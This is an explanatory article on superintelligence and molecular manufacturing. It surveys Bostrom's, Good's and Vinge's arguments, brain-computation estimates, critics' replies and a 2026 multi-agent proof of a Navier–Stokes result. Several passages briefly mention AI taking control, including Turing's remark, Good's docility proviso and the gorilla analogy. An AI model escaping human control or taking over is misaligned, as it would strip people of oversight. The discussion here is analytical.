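# Superintelligence, nanotechnology and the social changes attributed to them

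## What is claimed and what the terms mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Molecular manufacturing is a hypothetical way of making things, in which machines too small to see would join reactive molecules one after another, placing the atoms of an object where its designer planned. Since the 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have argued that machines cleverer than people would do research far faster than people do, and that molecular manufacturing would be among the results. In their account, these new abilities would then change who does a society's work, who governs it and what people live for. Parts of this idea go back to the 1950s and 1960s, and critics answered Bostrom's version in an academic journal in 2003.

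### Superintelligence

Bostrom has defined superintelligence in several ways. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998, dating from 1997) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) is stricter and requires the system to drastically outperform the best living people "in every way", presumably including art and literature. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) returns to "practically every field" but requires an intellect that "vastly outperforms" the best human brains. The 2003 wording is the most useful because it allows a machine a few weak spots but requires a wide margin everywhere else.

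None of these definitions depends on how a superintelligence works. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. The 1998 paper also leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

Bostrom says his definition excludes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it could only play chess and even at chess was not vastly better than the best people. Today's chess programs are vastly better, but they are still too narrow to qualify. He also excludes corporations and the scientific community, although they do things that no individual could, because they are not integrated enough to count as a single intellect and in many fields they do worse than one person. For instance, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

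The conversation example is somewhat weak, since a company can have an employee speak for it. Integration matters more to the distinction, and it comes in degrees. The British statistician I. J. Good had already remarked in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that if several machines communicated tightly enough, whether they were one machine or many would be a matter of definition. A large team of AI programs working on one problem falls somewhere between a corporation, which Bostrom excludes, and "an ensemble of networked computers", which Bostrom admits.

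Speed also complicates the definition of superintelligence. Human-level AI means a machine with the general-purpose ability of a person, as opposed to skill at one task. Bostrom uses "weak superintelligence" for a mind with that ability that only runs much faster. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that speed alone would achieve much. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and wondered whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. The comparison underestimates a fast human mind, which could do a century of research in a year if the research needed only thought.

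### Molecular manufacturing

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler brought the idea of nanotechnology to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which divided all technology into two styles. "Bulk technology" handles atoms in large groups, as when people chip flint, bake clay, make steel, or etch patterns into silicon with light. "Molecular technology" would handle individual atoms and molecules under control. Drexler classed the microchip as bulk technology because a transistor of that time still held trillions of atoms.

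So the distinction lies in the method, and small size is not enough. Transistors have shrunk enormously since 1986, and some of their layers are now only a few atoms thick, but chip factories still deposit material and etch it away in bulk. Much the same is true of other products sold as nanotechnology, such as the fine mineral particles in sunscreen or thin protective coatings on glass. Their makers control the average grain size or the film thickness, but not the position of each atom.

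The word "nanotechnology" has caused a good deal of confusion because it is used for different things. A review of one of Drexler's later books on the website Fourmilab credits him with coining it for engineering with atomic precision, though a Japanese paper had used it in a different sense in 1974. Other researchers and companies later stretched it to cover almost anything very small. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, uses the narrow meaning, defining "molecular nanotechnology" as the anticipated ability to build a wide range of large structures, including computers, with atomic precision.

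Mechanosynthesis is the forming or breaking of chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the parts that react. Molecules in a solution ordinarily meet by chance, but in mechanosynthesis a machine would press them together and use physical force to supply any energy the reaction needs, according to the technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. An assembler is a molecular machine that builds structures in this way, possibly including copies of itself. The copying matters most for the economics, because a factory that makes more factories could become cheap very quickly. The same survey quotes a warning from Drexler himself that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". Living cells contain molecular machines that build proteins to instructions, but whether engineers could make assemblers of Drexler's kind has long been disputed.

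### Structural change

Bostrom expected machine intelligence to have wide-ranging consequences for almost every issue that humanity will face in this century. That claim is hard to test because many inventions affect almost every issue a little. A narrower term is structural change, which here means a change in who or what does a society's work, who makes its decisions, or how fast its economy and technology develop. New products within existing arrangements do not count, however many people buy them.

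Agriculture clearly counts as a structural change. Farming replaced foraging as most people's daily work. Rulers could tax stored grain and use it to feed soldiers and officials, and denser populations invented more. These changes took thousands of years, so a structural change doesn't have to be sudden.

Antibiotics were hugely important but, on this definition, mostly not structural. They saved enormous numbers of lives and made much surgery far safer, yet doctors went on treating patients, companies went on selling medicines, and the kinds of government stayed the same. A catalogue abstract for Drexler's *Engines of creation 2.0* (2006) ranks the impact of molecular nanotechnology with that of antibiotics, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons. Those three had quite different kinds of impact, and the Industrial Revolution is the clearest case of structural change among them.

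The smartphone is harder to classify because it is mainly a new product but has also brought some structural change. Billions of people use one to shop, navigate and keep in touch, while most of them do the same sort of job for the same sort of employer as before. But ride-hailing apps took over decisions that human dispatchers used to make, and a couple of companies now decide which programs reach most of the world's phones. This suggests that structural change is better treated as a matter of degree than as a yes-or-no test.

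In the foreword to Drexler's book, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky instead judged inventions by how much they had changed people's lives. He thought television had mattered less than radio, and radio less than the telephone. Airplanes had "merely" cut journeys from days to hours, after railways and cars had cut them from weeks to days. He found only two fair comparisons for nanotechnology in the material world: the move from sticks and stones to metals and cements, and the harnessing of electricity. He compared AI to language and writing. By either measure, the proponents have been predicting a change of the largest kind.

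### How the idea developed

In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing stated the core claim, that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes him.

Good proposed a mechanism in the 1962 essay, guessing that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A larger budget would then be enough for a machine with the intelligence of a baby, and a little more money would be enough for one with that of a baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a bigger and more economical one. Good expected explosive progress in science, unemployment because of efficient robots, and overpopulation because of the end of disease. Good recommended a single such machine under the control of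 the United Nations, and guessed 1978 as the date.

Three years later, Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the paper that most later writers cite. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way", according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. He also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge quotes that condition in full, but people often leave it out.

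Drexler's 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, added the claims about nanotechnology. Drexler expected human biochemists, rather than a superintelligence, to develop it step by step by designing proteins that act as machine parts. In the foreword, Minsky thought that once people began stacking atoms, fifty years might bring more change than all the time since the Middle Ages.

At a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, Vinge gave the argument its best-known name, the "Singularity", which he used for the point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Besides AI, he described three other routes to it. Computer networks might "wake up", close links between people and computers might produce superhuman users,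 or biologists might improve the human brain. He considered superhuman minds essential to the Singularity, because without them there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

Bostrom's *Predictions from Philosophy?* proposes that superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology would each quickly lead to the other, if molecular nanotechnology is feasible at all. A superhuman AI could work out how to build nanotechnology, and nanotechnology would let engineers build much faster replicas of the best human brains. At the time, Bostrom gave superintelligence a better than even chance of arriving within 40 years, and argued for its feasibility partly from estimates of the brain's computing power. But in a 2008 postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

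*When Machines Outsmart Humans*, which Bostrom wrote in 1999, drew the most direct criticism. The journal *Futures* printed it in 2003 and organised a symposium around it, with five commentaries:

- Jenkins, "Artificial Intelligence and the Real World"
- Steve Fuller, "When History Outsmarts Computers"
- Jerry Ravetz, "Outsmarting Turing"
- Graham Molitor, "Would machines actually cope?"
- Rakesh Kapoor, "When Humans Outsmart Themselves"

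Bostrom's reply in the next issue, *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* (2003), reduced the article to three claims: there is a substantial probability that machines will outsmart people within 50 years, this would have immense ramifications, and the possibility therefore deserves serious attention. By his account, some commentators doubted the first claim, one doubted the second, Kapoor mainly thought the whole development undesirable, and Molitor seemed to accept the article's main points.

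### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the reasoning of these authors runs as follows.

1. Engineers can build machines that surpass people in general ability.
2. Such machines would speed up research, including research on themselves.
3. That research would yield powerful physical technologies, molecular manufacturing among them.
4. These technologies would take effect faster than institutions could absorb them.

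Structural change follows, and it comes abruptly.

Bostrom states the early steps explicitly. In the 2003 paper on ethics, Bostrom expects the first superintelligence to quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee. Under molecular manufacturing, the paper lists very powerful computers, weapons that could disarm a nuclear power, and the end of aging and disease. Support for the last premise is more scattered. Bostrom thought the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, and added in the reply to critics that self-copying assemblers could make their products widely available in a short time. Those claims concern how fast machines improve and goods spread. How fast courts, schools and legislatures can adapt is a separate question, on which computer science has little to offer.

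The premises depend on one another less than their numbering suggests. Faster research does not strictly require machines that surpass people in general ability. Good accepted that machine intelligence might reach a limit, but still expected the lesser machines to "almost certainly transform both scientific research and trading methods". General ability also does not guarantee runaway self-improvement. Bostrom conceded that AI research might show diminishing returns once researchers had made the easiest advances.

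The premise about physical technologies holds only if research speeds up and the laws of physics allow the proposed devices. If assemblers are possible, human chemists might build them without help from superintelligence, as Drexler expected. Institutions could also fall behind without any assemblers, if software alone changed fast enough. Structural change can also be slow, as it was with agriculture, but its speed determines how much warning people get and whether they can correct mistakes along the way.

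Even if only the first two premises hold, so that very capable machines speed up research but no molecular factories follow, a good deal would still change. Bostrom points out that a second copy of an artificial mind costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it, and that economists might come to class such machines as labour instead of capital. If employers adopted them, machines could do most of a society's mental work and set the pace of its science, and both would be structural changes. It would remain unclear who makes the decisions, since the machines might act for their owners or, as both Bostrom and Vinge expected, be capable of making their own plans. Physical goods would still come from mines, farms and ordinary factories that take years to build. Institutions would therefore have more time to adapt, and one of the main reasons to expect the more extravagant items on Bostrom's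 list would be gone.

In December 2026 AI systems can converse on almost any subject, write most kinds of software and work through long computer tasks with little supervision, including many that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. AI is no longer narrow in the way Deep Blue was. Systems that outdo mathematicians on problems with checkable answers do less well at open-ended research, though, and they still state falsehoods with confidence. AI systems do not vastly outperform the best people in practically every field, so they fall short of superintelligence as Bostrom defined it in 2003.

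## The human brain as a guide to what machines need

The argument starts from the premise that engineers can build machines that surpass people in general ability. Bostrom supports this premise by pointing to the human brain. The brain is a physical object that thinks, so general intelligence must be physically possible. Its processing power also gives an idea of how fast a computer would have to be to do the same work.

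Few people would dispute that general intelligence is possible, since people have it, but the example of the brain leaves several questions open. A digital computer would have to be able to reproduce whatever in the brain matters for thinking. Bostrom assumed that it could, and considered Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose's suggestion that the brain relies on quantum effects inside its cells implausible. Evolution also took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain, so the brain's existence is no evidence that engineers could find a comparable design in fifty years. The brain is also an example only of human-level intelligence, so other arguments are needed to show that anything far cleverer is possible.

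In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom listed three things an artificial intelligence needs: hardware, software, and input and output mechanisms. He called the input and output "trivial", because video cameras, speakers and robot arms already existed. Hardware was still too slow but improving steadily. He admitted the software was the hardest part to forecast, and offered only general reasons to think that somebody would develop it.

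### The hardware calculation

Bostrom wrote that typical estimates of the brain's processing power ranged from 100 million to 100 billion MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ instructions per second. The highest estimate is a thousand times the lowest because the two come from different methods.

The lower figure comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, to match a retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS. Moravec thought chess supported this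 estimate. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The chess comparison adds little support, because Moravec had not measured that fraction.

Bostrom calculated the upper figure by counting signals, assuming 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second along each connection, and 5 bits of information per signal. This gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true requirement could not be much higher and might be much lower, since many neurons seem to fire together and carry the same message.

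The upper estimate of 10¹⁷ operations per second holds only if most of the chemistry inside a neuron is irrelevant to thought. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom discussed the Blue Brain project, a Swiss and American attempt to simulate a small column of brain tissue in great detail. Simulating a whole brain in real time at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 200 times the upper estimate.

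Bostrom based his forecast on Blue Gene, a supercomputer that IBM was working on and that was supposed to exceed 1 billion MIPS around 2005. Computers would have to become 100 times faster to reach the upper figure of 100 billion MIPS, which takes about 6.6 doublings. Bostrom used "Moore's law" loosely to mean the historical tendency of computing power to double every eighteen months to two years. At two years per doubling, the fastest supercomputer would reach the upper figure a little over 13 years after 2005, in 2018, which is consistent with Bostrom's forecast of "before 2019".

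The date is not very sensitive to errors in the brain estimate. If matching the brain takes ten times more computing power than Bostrom assumed, the date moves back by less than seven years. If it takes a thousand times more, the date is about 2038. Bostrom could therefore say that the exact numbers hardly mattered and that the hardware would almost certainly exist well before 2050, as long as Moore's law held.

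### The supercomputer record

In October 2005 the fastest supercomputer was IBM's Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, according to Bostrom's postscript. That was about a quarter of the speed planned for Blue Gene, but it already exceeded Moravec's figure for the brain.

Supercomputers then caught up. In June 2018 an American machine called Summit became the first to pass 100 petaflops, or 10¹⁷ operations per second, as ServerWatch reported in *Top500 Supercomputer List Crowns New U.S. Champ* (2018). The ranking organisation TOP500 (2018) put its speed at 122.3 petaflops. Supercomputers therefore reached the upper figure in the year Bostrom's calculation implied, because the record speed had doubled about every 17 months since 2005 instead of every two years. Growth has since slowed to about one doubling every two years. The record holder in November 2026 is LineShine, in Shenzhen,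 China, at 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). This is 22 times Bostrom's upper figure, but only about a ninth of what a simulation in Blue Brain's detail would need.

The figures agree less closely than they seem to because they count different operations. Moravec counted the ordinary instructions in a vision program, and Bostrom's upper figure treats each bit that crosses a connection as one operation. TOP500 counts the arithmetic operations a computer does on numbers with decimal places as it solves a huge set of equations. A computer can be very fast at one kind of work and slow at another. Deep Blue played chess like a 3-million-MIPS machine, but Moravec estimated its general-purpose power at only 1,000 MIPS.

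LineShine shows the same problem. Xinhua reports that it reaches 22 petaflops, a hundredth of its headline speed, on a second benchmark that depends more on how quickly a computer can fetch data from memory. LineShine leads that ranking too, so no ranked supercomputer has yet reached 10¹⁷ flops by this measure. The second benchmark may be the more relevant one, because a simulated brain would have to move a great deal of data.

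Moravec wrongly expected AI researchers to wait for cheap computers rather than use the fastest hardware. He thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". By 2026, however, AI had priority for new hardware. Shilov (2026) reports in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that only 27 new systems joined the November supercomputer ranking, the fewest in its history, and that AI data centres are absorbing the new hardware. The ranking therefore understates the computing power available for AI.

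### Bostrom's dated forecasts

In 1997, Bostrom gave better than even odds that superintelligence would arrive within 40 years, or by 2037. In the reply to critics, Bostrom claimed only a "substantial probability" that machines will outsmart people within 50 years, or by 2049 if the period starts in 1999.

The later forecast is much safer. "Substantial" could mean 20% or 60%, and outsmarting people is a less demanding standard than superintelligence as he defined it in 1997. His 2008 postscript, which gave a less than 50% chance by 2033, isn't necessarily a retreat. He could have held both views at once, since 2033 is four years earlier than 2037.

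None of these dates has passed. In 2008 Bostrom saw no major breakthrough in general AI, even though supercomputers had been faster than Moravec's estimate of the brain for three years. Given what AI systems can do in December 2026, the forecasts now look far more reasonable. Whether they are correct depends on how far AI still is from superintelligence, which cannot be measured from gains in computer speed.

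### The software he expected and the software that came

Bostrom expected neuroscience to supply the software. Researchers would work out the brain's learning rules and the rough layout of a newborn's brain, and program both into a computer. They would then teach the system like a toddler, through cameras, microphones and robot limbs. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough by 2012. He also mentioned the more exotic option of scanning a frozen brain with nanomachines and simulating it on a computer.

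His main reason for optimism was that the brain seems to have only a few learning rules and little built-in knowledge. In one experiment on newborn ferrets, researchers redirected signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that part became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use the visual part of the brain to read Braille. If one region can learn another's job, much of an adult's ability must come from learning rather than inborn wiring, so engineers would have less to copy.

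Engineers ended up building artificial neural networks that resemble the brain only loosely, and trained them with backpropagation. This procedure works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. Bostrom had written in 1997 that backpropagation "doesn't scale well" beyond a few thousand neurons. He also doubted that anyone could provide the detailed corrections it needs, except in specialised tasks.

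Written text provides a vast supply of training exercises with the answers included, because a network that predicts the next word of a passage can compare its guess with the word that follows. The large language models behind today's chatbots learned from enormous quantities of text in this way. Their developers then train them by reinforcement, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

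Bostrom was partly right, but for the wrong reason. He was right that machines would learn their abilities instead of having programmers write them in, and that slow hardware had held earlier researchers back. He also suggested that some form of learning from reward would be necessary. But he looked to neuroscience for the learning method and dismissed the one that worked. Because he also allowed for "other ways that we have not yet thought of", almost any successful route would have fit his conclusion, so the success of language models is weak evidence for his particular reasoning.

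An earlier forecast shows that an estimate of the brain's computing speed is not enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive. In 1988 Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ operations per second and expected human-level AI around 2010, when he thought supercomputers would reach that speed. According to the figures in Bostrom's article, they reached it about a decade early, but there was still no human-level AI in 2010.

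### The objections of Jenkins and Ravetz

Two of the commentators in *Futures* criticized this part of the argument, and Bostrom quotes their main points in his reply. Ellen Jenkins was astonished that he considered input and output trivial. She objected that human experience is more than signal processing, because culture, social life and emotion shape what people perceive and think. Bostrom answered that people with severe sensory or motor disabilities can develop normal minds through channels much narrower than the video and sound channels available to a computer.

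Bostrom's answer addresses the amount of information but not its source. A deaf and blind child still grows up among people who teach, comfort and correct them. Language models have since provided some evidence for each side. They acquired wide abilities without a body or a childhood, mainly from text, which carries even less information than the input Bostrom had in mind. But the text was a record of human culture, and a model trained only on video of empty landscapes would presumably have learned far less.

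Jenkins also complained that Bostrom had left out emotion. Bostrom replied that his argument did not depend on which faculties make up human thinking. A machine modelled on the brain, he said, would have emotions, or something like them, to whatever extent it needed them to function at a human level. That was a fair reply as long as engineers were going to copy the brain. They did not, so it no longer explains why a machine should have whatever emotion contributes to human judgment. It is now better to answer the objection by testing what the machines can do.

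Her charge that AI developers treat processing speed as intelligence was less accurate. Bostrom pointed out that he had used the brain's speed only to estimate what hardware would be necessary, and that intelligence also depends on software. His 1997 paper gives the example of whales and dolphins, which have much bigger cortices than people yet lack abstract language, so a lot of hardware is evidently not enough.

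Jerry Ravetz raised the more practical objection that anyone who knew how often large computer systems malfunction would soon give up "fantasies about those Turing machines just getting smarter and smarter". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had similarly argued that as software grows, its faults and bulk cancel the benefit of faster machines. Bostrom replied that this applied at most to the classical approach, in which programmers write out the rules. He argued that brains work reliably although their cells are unreliable, and that machines using the same principles would tolerate errors too.

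Ravetz was describing a real problem, but it did not stop AI. The program that runs a neural network is fairly short, and most of the network's ability lies in billions of numbers set during training, so programmers don't have to keep millions of rules consistent. Bostrom was right that learned systems would avoid this problem, though their designers did not take the solution from the brain. But learned systems have their own faults, such as confident false statements, which can be harder to fix than an ordinary bug because there is no faulty line of code to correct.

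### Later estimates and their critics

The estimates have changed little. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report to Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. He found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible, almost the range that Bostrom had used. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and put the chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹ below 10%. But he stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter. He was also estimating how much computing would be enough with the right software, and a clever design might need much less.

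Carlsmith also distinguished between running an AI system and training it, a difference Bostrom's calculation leaves out. One image-recognition network needed about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. A computer with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second would need more than thirty years for that, and one at Bostrom's upper figure would need about twelve days. The amount of computation needed for training helps explain why nothing dramatic happened in 2005, when supercomputers first passed the lower estimate.

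In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, estimated how much computation it would take to train a system with human abilities and when developers would be able to afford it. Cotra based the estimate on several comparisons with biology. One used the size of the brain, and another added up the computation done by the nervous systems of every animal in evolutionary history. Cotra put the chance of "transformative AI" by 2052 at 50%, as the blogger Scott Alexander relates in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

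In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the whole method. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy in completely different ways, and he argues that they use computation just as differently. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, whereas a chip can carry out billions of steps one after another. The brain makes up for its slower speed with enormous numbers of neurons.

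In his view, the arrival date depends on how much hardware there is, how much researchers know, and how much hardware a given state of knowledge requires. Only the first is easy to graph. The hardware requirement keeps falling as researchers learn more, but nobody knows how fast, and the rate can't be inferred from the brain.

The comparison with watts is a little unfair. Engineers can cut the energy that each calculation uses without changing the calculation, so energy is further removed from thinking than computation is. The brain is also some evidence that a certain amount of computation can be enough for thinking. But Yudkowsky's point about knowledge greatly weakens the case for any precise date, including one based on Bostrom's figures.

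Events since 2020 bear this out, though not quite as Yudkowsky expected. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra was roughly right about spending on AI and the falling price of computing. Cotra's big mistake was to underestimate progress in algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into ability. Largely on the evidence of one study of image recognition, Cotra expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. Because of this and some smaller errors, Cotra forecast that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

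Yudkowsky had also predicted that some new approach would make such calculations obsolete, but Alexander sees no sign of one so far. Progress has been smooth enough to measure, and when another analyst put the corrected growth rates into an updated version of Cotra's model, it gave a date of 2030. The correction relied on data from the years the model was supposed to predict, which makes the result less impressive.

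David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's blog, found a more basic weakness, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra had estimated how far AI methods lagged behind the brain by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. She concluded that AI was probably a few hundred times less efficient than the brain. But most of these comparisons don't depend on the state of AI research, so they would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

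## How far comparisons between human and machine minds hold

Estimates of the brain's computing speed concern how much hardware a machine would need. Bostrom and others have also compared machines with people to describe what such a machine could do. In these comparisons, it would think like a person but faster, anyone with enough hardware could run a second copy of it, and it might outclass people as people outclass gorillas. The comparisons support different conclusions, and some are much stronger than others.

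Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, explains that builders could improve such a system by adding minds or organising them better. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and far cleverer, so it can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice.

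### Speed

In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom used Moore's law to estimate how fast machines could think. If computer speed doubles every two years, a machine that starts out thinking as fast as a person would think 128 times as fast after fourteen years, or seven doublings. He thought better software would probably make this happen sooner.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on better hardware making each mind faster. For decades that was a safe assumption, because programs ran faster on each new computer. Since the mid-2000s, however, processor clock speeds have risen only a little, and chipmakers have mostly added processors that work in parallel. Extra processors help a lot when a task splits into parts, but much less when each step of a thought needs the result of the step before. Seven doublings of this kind might give 128 minds at the original speed, or one much larger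 mind, instead of one that thinks 128 times as fast.

Speeding up a mind also doesn't speed up the world around it, as Bostrom himself pointed out in a note to *Predictions from Philosophy?*. To a mind running a million times faster than a person's, everything around it would seem to happen a million times more slowly, so one second would feel like eleven and a half days. Bostrom expected this to cause psychological problems and make sense data hard to interpret, so he rejected the "naive way" of copying a brain, speeding it up and leaving it in the ordinary world. *Superintelligence 5* mentions two ways such a mind might cope: being very small or living in a virtual environment.

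At 128 times human speed, the problem is milder but still important. An experiment that takes a day would feel like waiting four months. If half of a project is thinking and half is waiting for equipment, thinking 128 times as fast makes the whole project less than twice as fast. If only a tenth is waiting, the project goes about nine times as fast. The speed comparison is therefore most useful for work such as mathematics and programming, which involve little waiting.

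Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, raised a related objection in a talk that he published on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). He listed six premises that he thought Bostrom's argument needs:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, which engineers could in principle imitate.
3. Minds much cleverer than ours are possible.
4. Computers can still become far smaller and faster.
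5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics.
6. It would want to improve itself, and would do so repeatedly.

Cegłowski mostly did not dispute the claims about physics and hardware, but he doubted that an artificial mind could mature at electronic speed. Children need years of contact with the world and with other people, and more intelligent animals tend to have longer childhoods. A young AI would have only humans to learn from, so he expected it to develop on a human timescale.

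The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, answered Cegłowski point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). A doctor who sees twenty patients a day for twenty years has about 100,000 consultations. MIRI estimated that Britain's National Health Service handles that many in 3.6 hours, so a system that learned from one year of its records would have the equivalent of 50,000 years of medical experience.

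Language models have largely confirmed MIRI's view. They learned from text that people had already written, so nobody had to wait for the events to happen again. But they needed vastly more words than any child hears, and a record contains only what somebody noticed and wrote down. A doctor can get new information by asking a patient another question or trying a different drug. Learning from records can be extremely fast, but finding out something that nobody has recorded still takes as long as the experiment does.

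### Copying

Each human expert takes decades to educate, but a software expert can be duplicated by copying a file. Bostrom put the cost of a copy, excluding hardware, at "close to zero".

This comparison depends less than the others on what minds are like. It holds for any machine that can do some useful work, whether or not the machine resembles a brain or its abilities fall on a scale. It also applies to learning. If one copy acquires a skill, its operators can pass the improved version to all the others, whereas a school can't transfer a skill from one pupil to the rest in this way.

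Cegłowski thought that people who worry about AI overrate individual minds. In the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, a brilliant professor and six other castaways cannot build a boat. Similarly, he argued, Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make microchips again if stranded on a desert island, because the ability belongs to a whole civilisation. MIRI replied that machines would have the advantage here, because a server farm would hold "an Einstein per blade" (one for each circuit board in its racks), all starting with humanity's accumulated knowledge.

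MIRI's reply addresses only part of the objection. Copying and stored text can supply the colleagues and libraries that the chip designers on the island would lack, but not the mines, power stations and clean rooms. Copies of one system also tend to share its blind spots, so agreement among a thousand copies is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent experts.

### The Navier–Stokes run

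In September 2026, OpenAI in effect carried out a large test of copying and collective work. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about ninety years whether smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased OpenAI model, proved that it can. The program Lean then checked the proof step by step, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports.

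The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's figures in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started, and formalizing and checking it took another 17 hours. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours in total, or about 440 years at 2,000 working hours a year. That is an upper limit, since some probably started later or stopped sooner. The same figures imply that each agent wrote at least 40 tokens a second on average, perhaps ten times the pace of ordinary speech. The number of agents contributed far more than their individual speed.

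OpenAI's executives put the cost of the hardware in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the whole effort, which also covered the other open Millennium problems and a few more, would have cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model. Navier–Stokes accounted for a little under half the tokens, or about $6.5 million. Spread over 880,000 hours, that is about $7 an hour, which is cheap for a mathematician. But Bostrom's "close to zero" applies only to making a copy, so the number of copies that can run still depends on someone's budget.

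The problem also suited a large group of agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) describes groups of agents trying different approaches while OpenAI's researchers carried useful ideas between them. Thousands of failed attempts did no harm, because Lean could confirm the one that worked. If 10,000 agents were asked how to reform a pension system, they would produce many proposals, and no program could identify the right one. The run therefore falls short of what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, which requires a group to far outperform any existing mind "across many very general domains", according to the EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Collective superintelligence*.

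It is less certain how much the agents achieved without drawing on earlier work. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had worked on related problems for almost a year with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's. Scientific American reports that OpenAI launched its agents after hearing rumours of a breakthrough, and that its proof followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Even the rumour was useful, because it suggested that such problems could now be solved. None of this affects the validity of the proof, but the figure of 88 hours may understate the work behind it.

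### Gorillas and the quality of thought

Quality is harder to argue for than speed or number, because nobody can describe in detail what a much cleverer mind would think. Bostrom's 2014 book relies on a comparison with gorillas, which are far stronger than people but whose survival now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do. He argued that humanity's future would likewise depend on a machine superintelligence. The reasoning goes back at least to *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2009), a short essay that shares the later book's title and credits humanity's dominant position to "the unique ingenuity of our brains" rather than to muscles or teeth.

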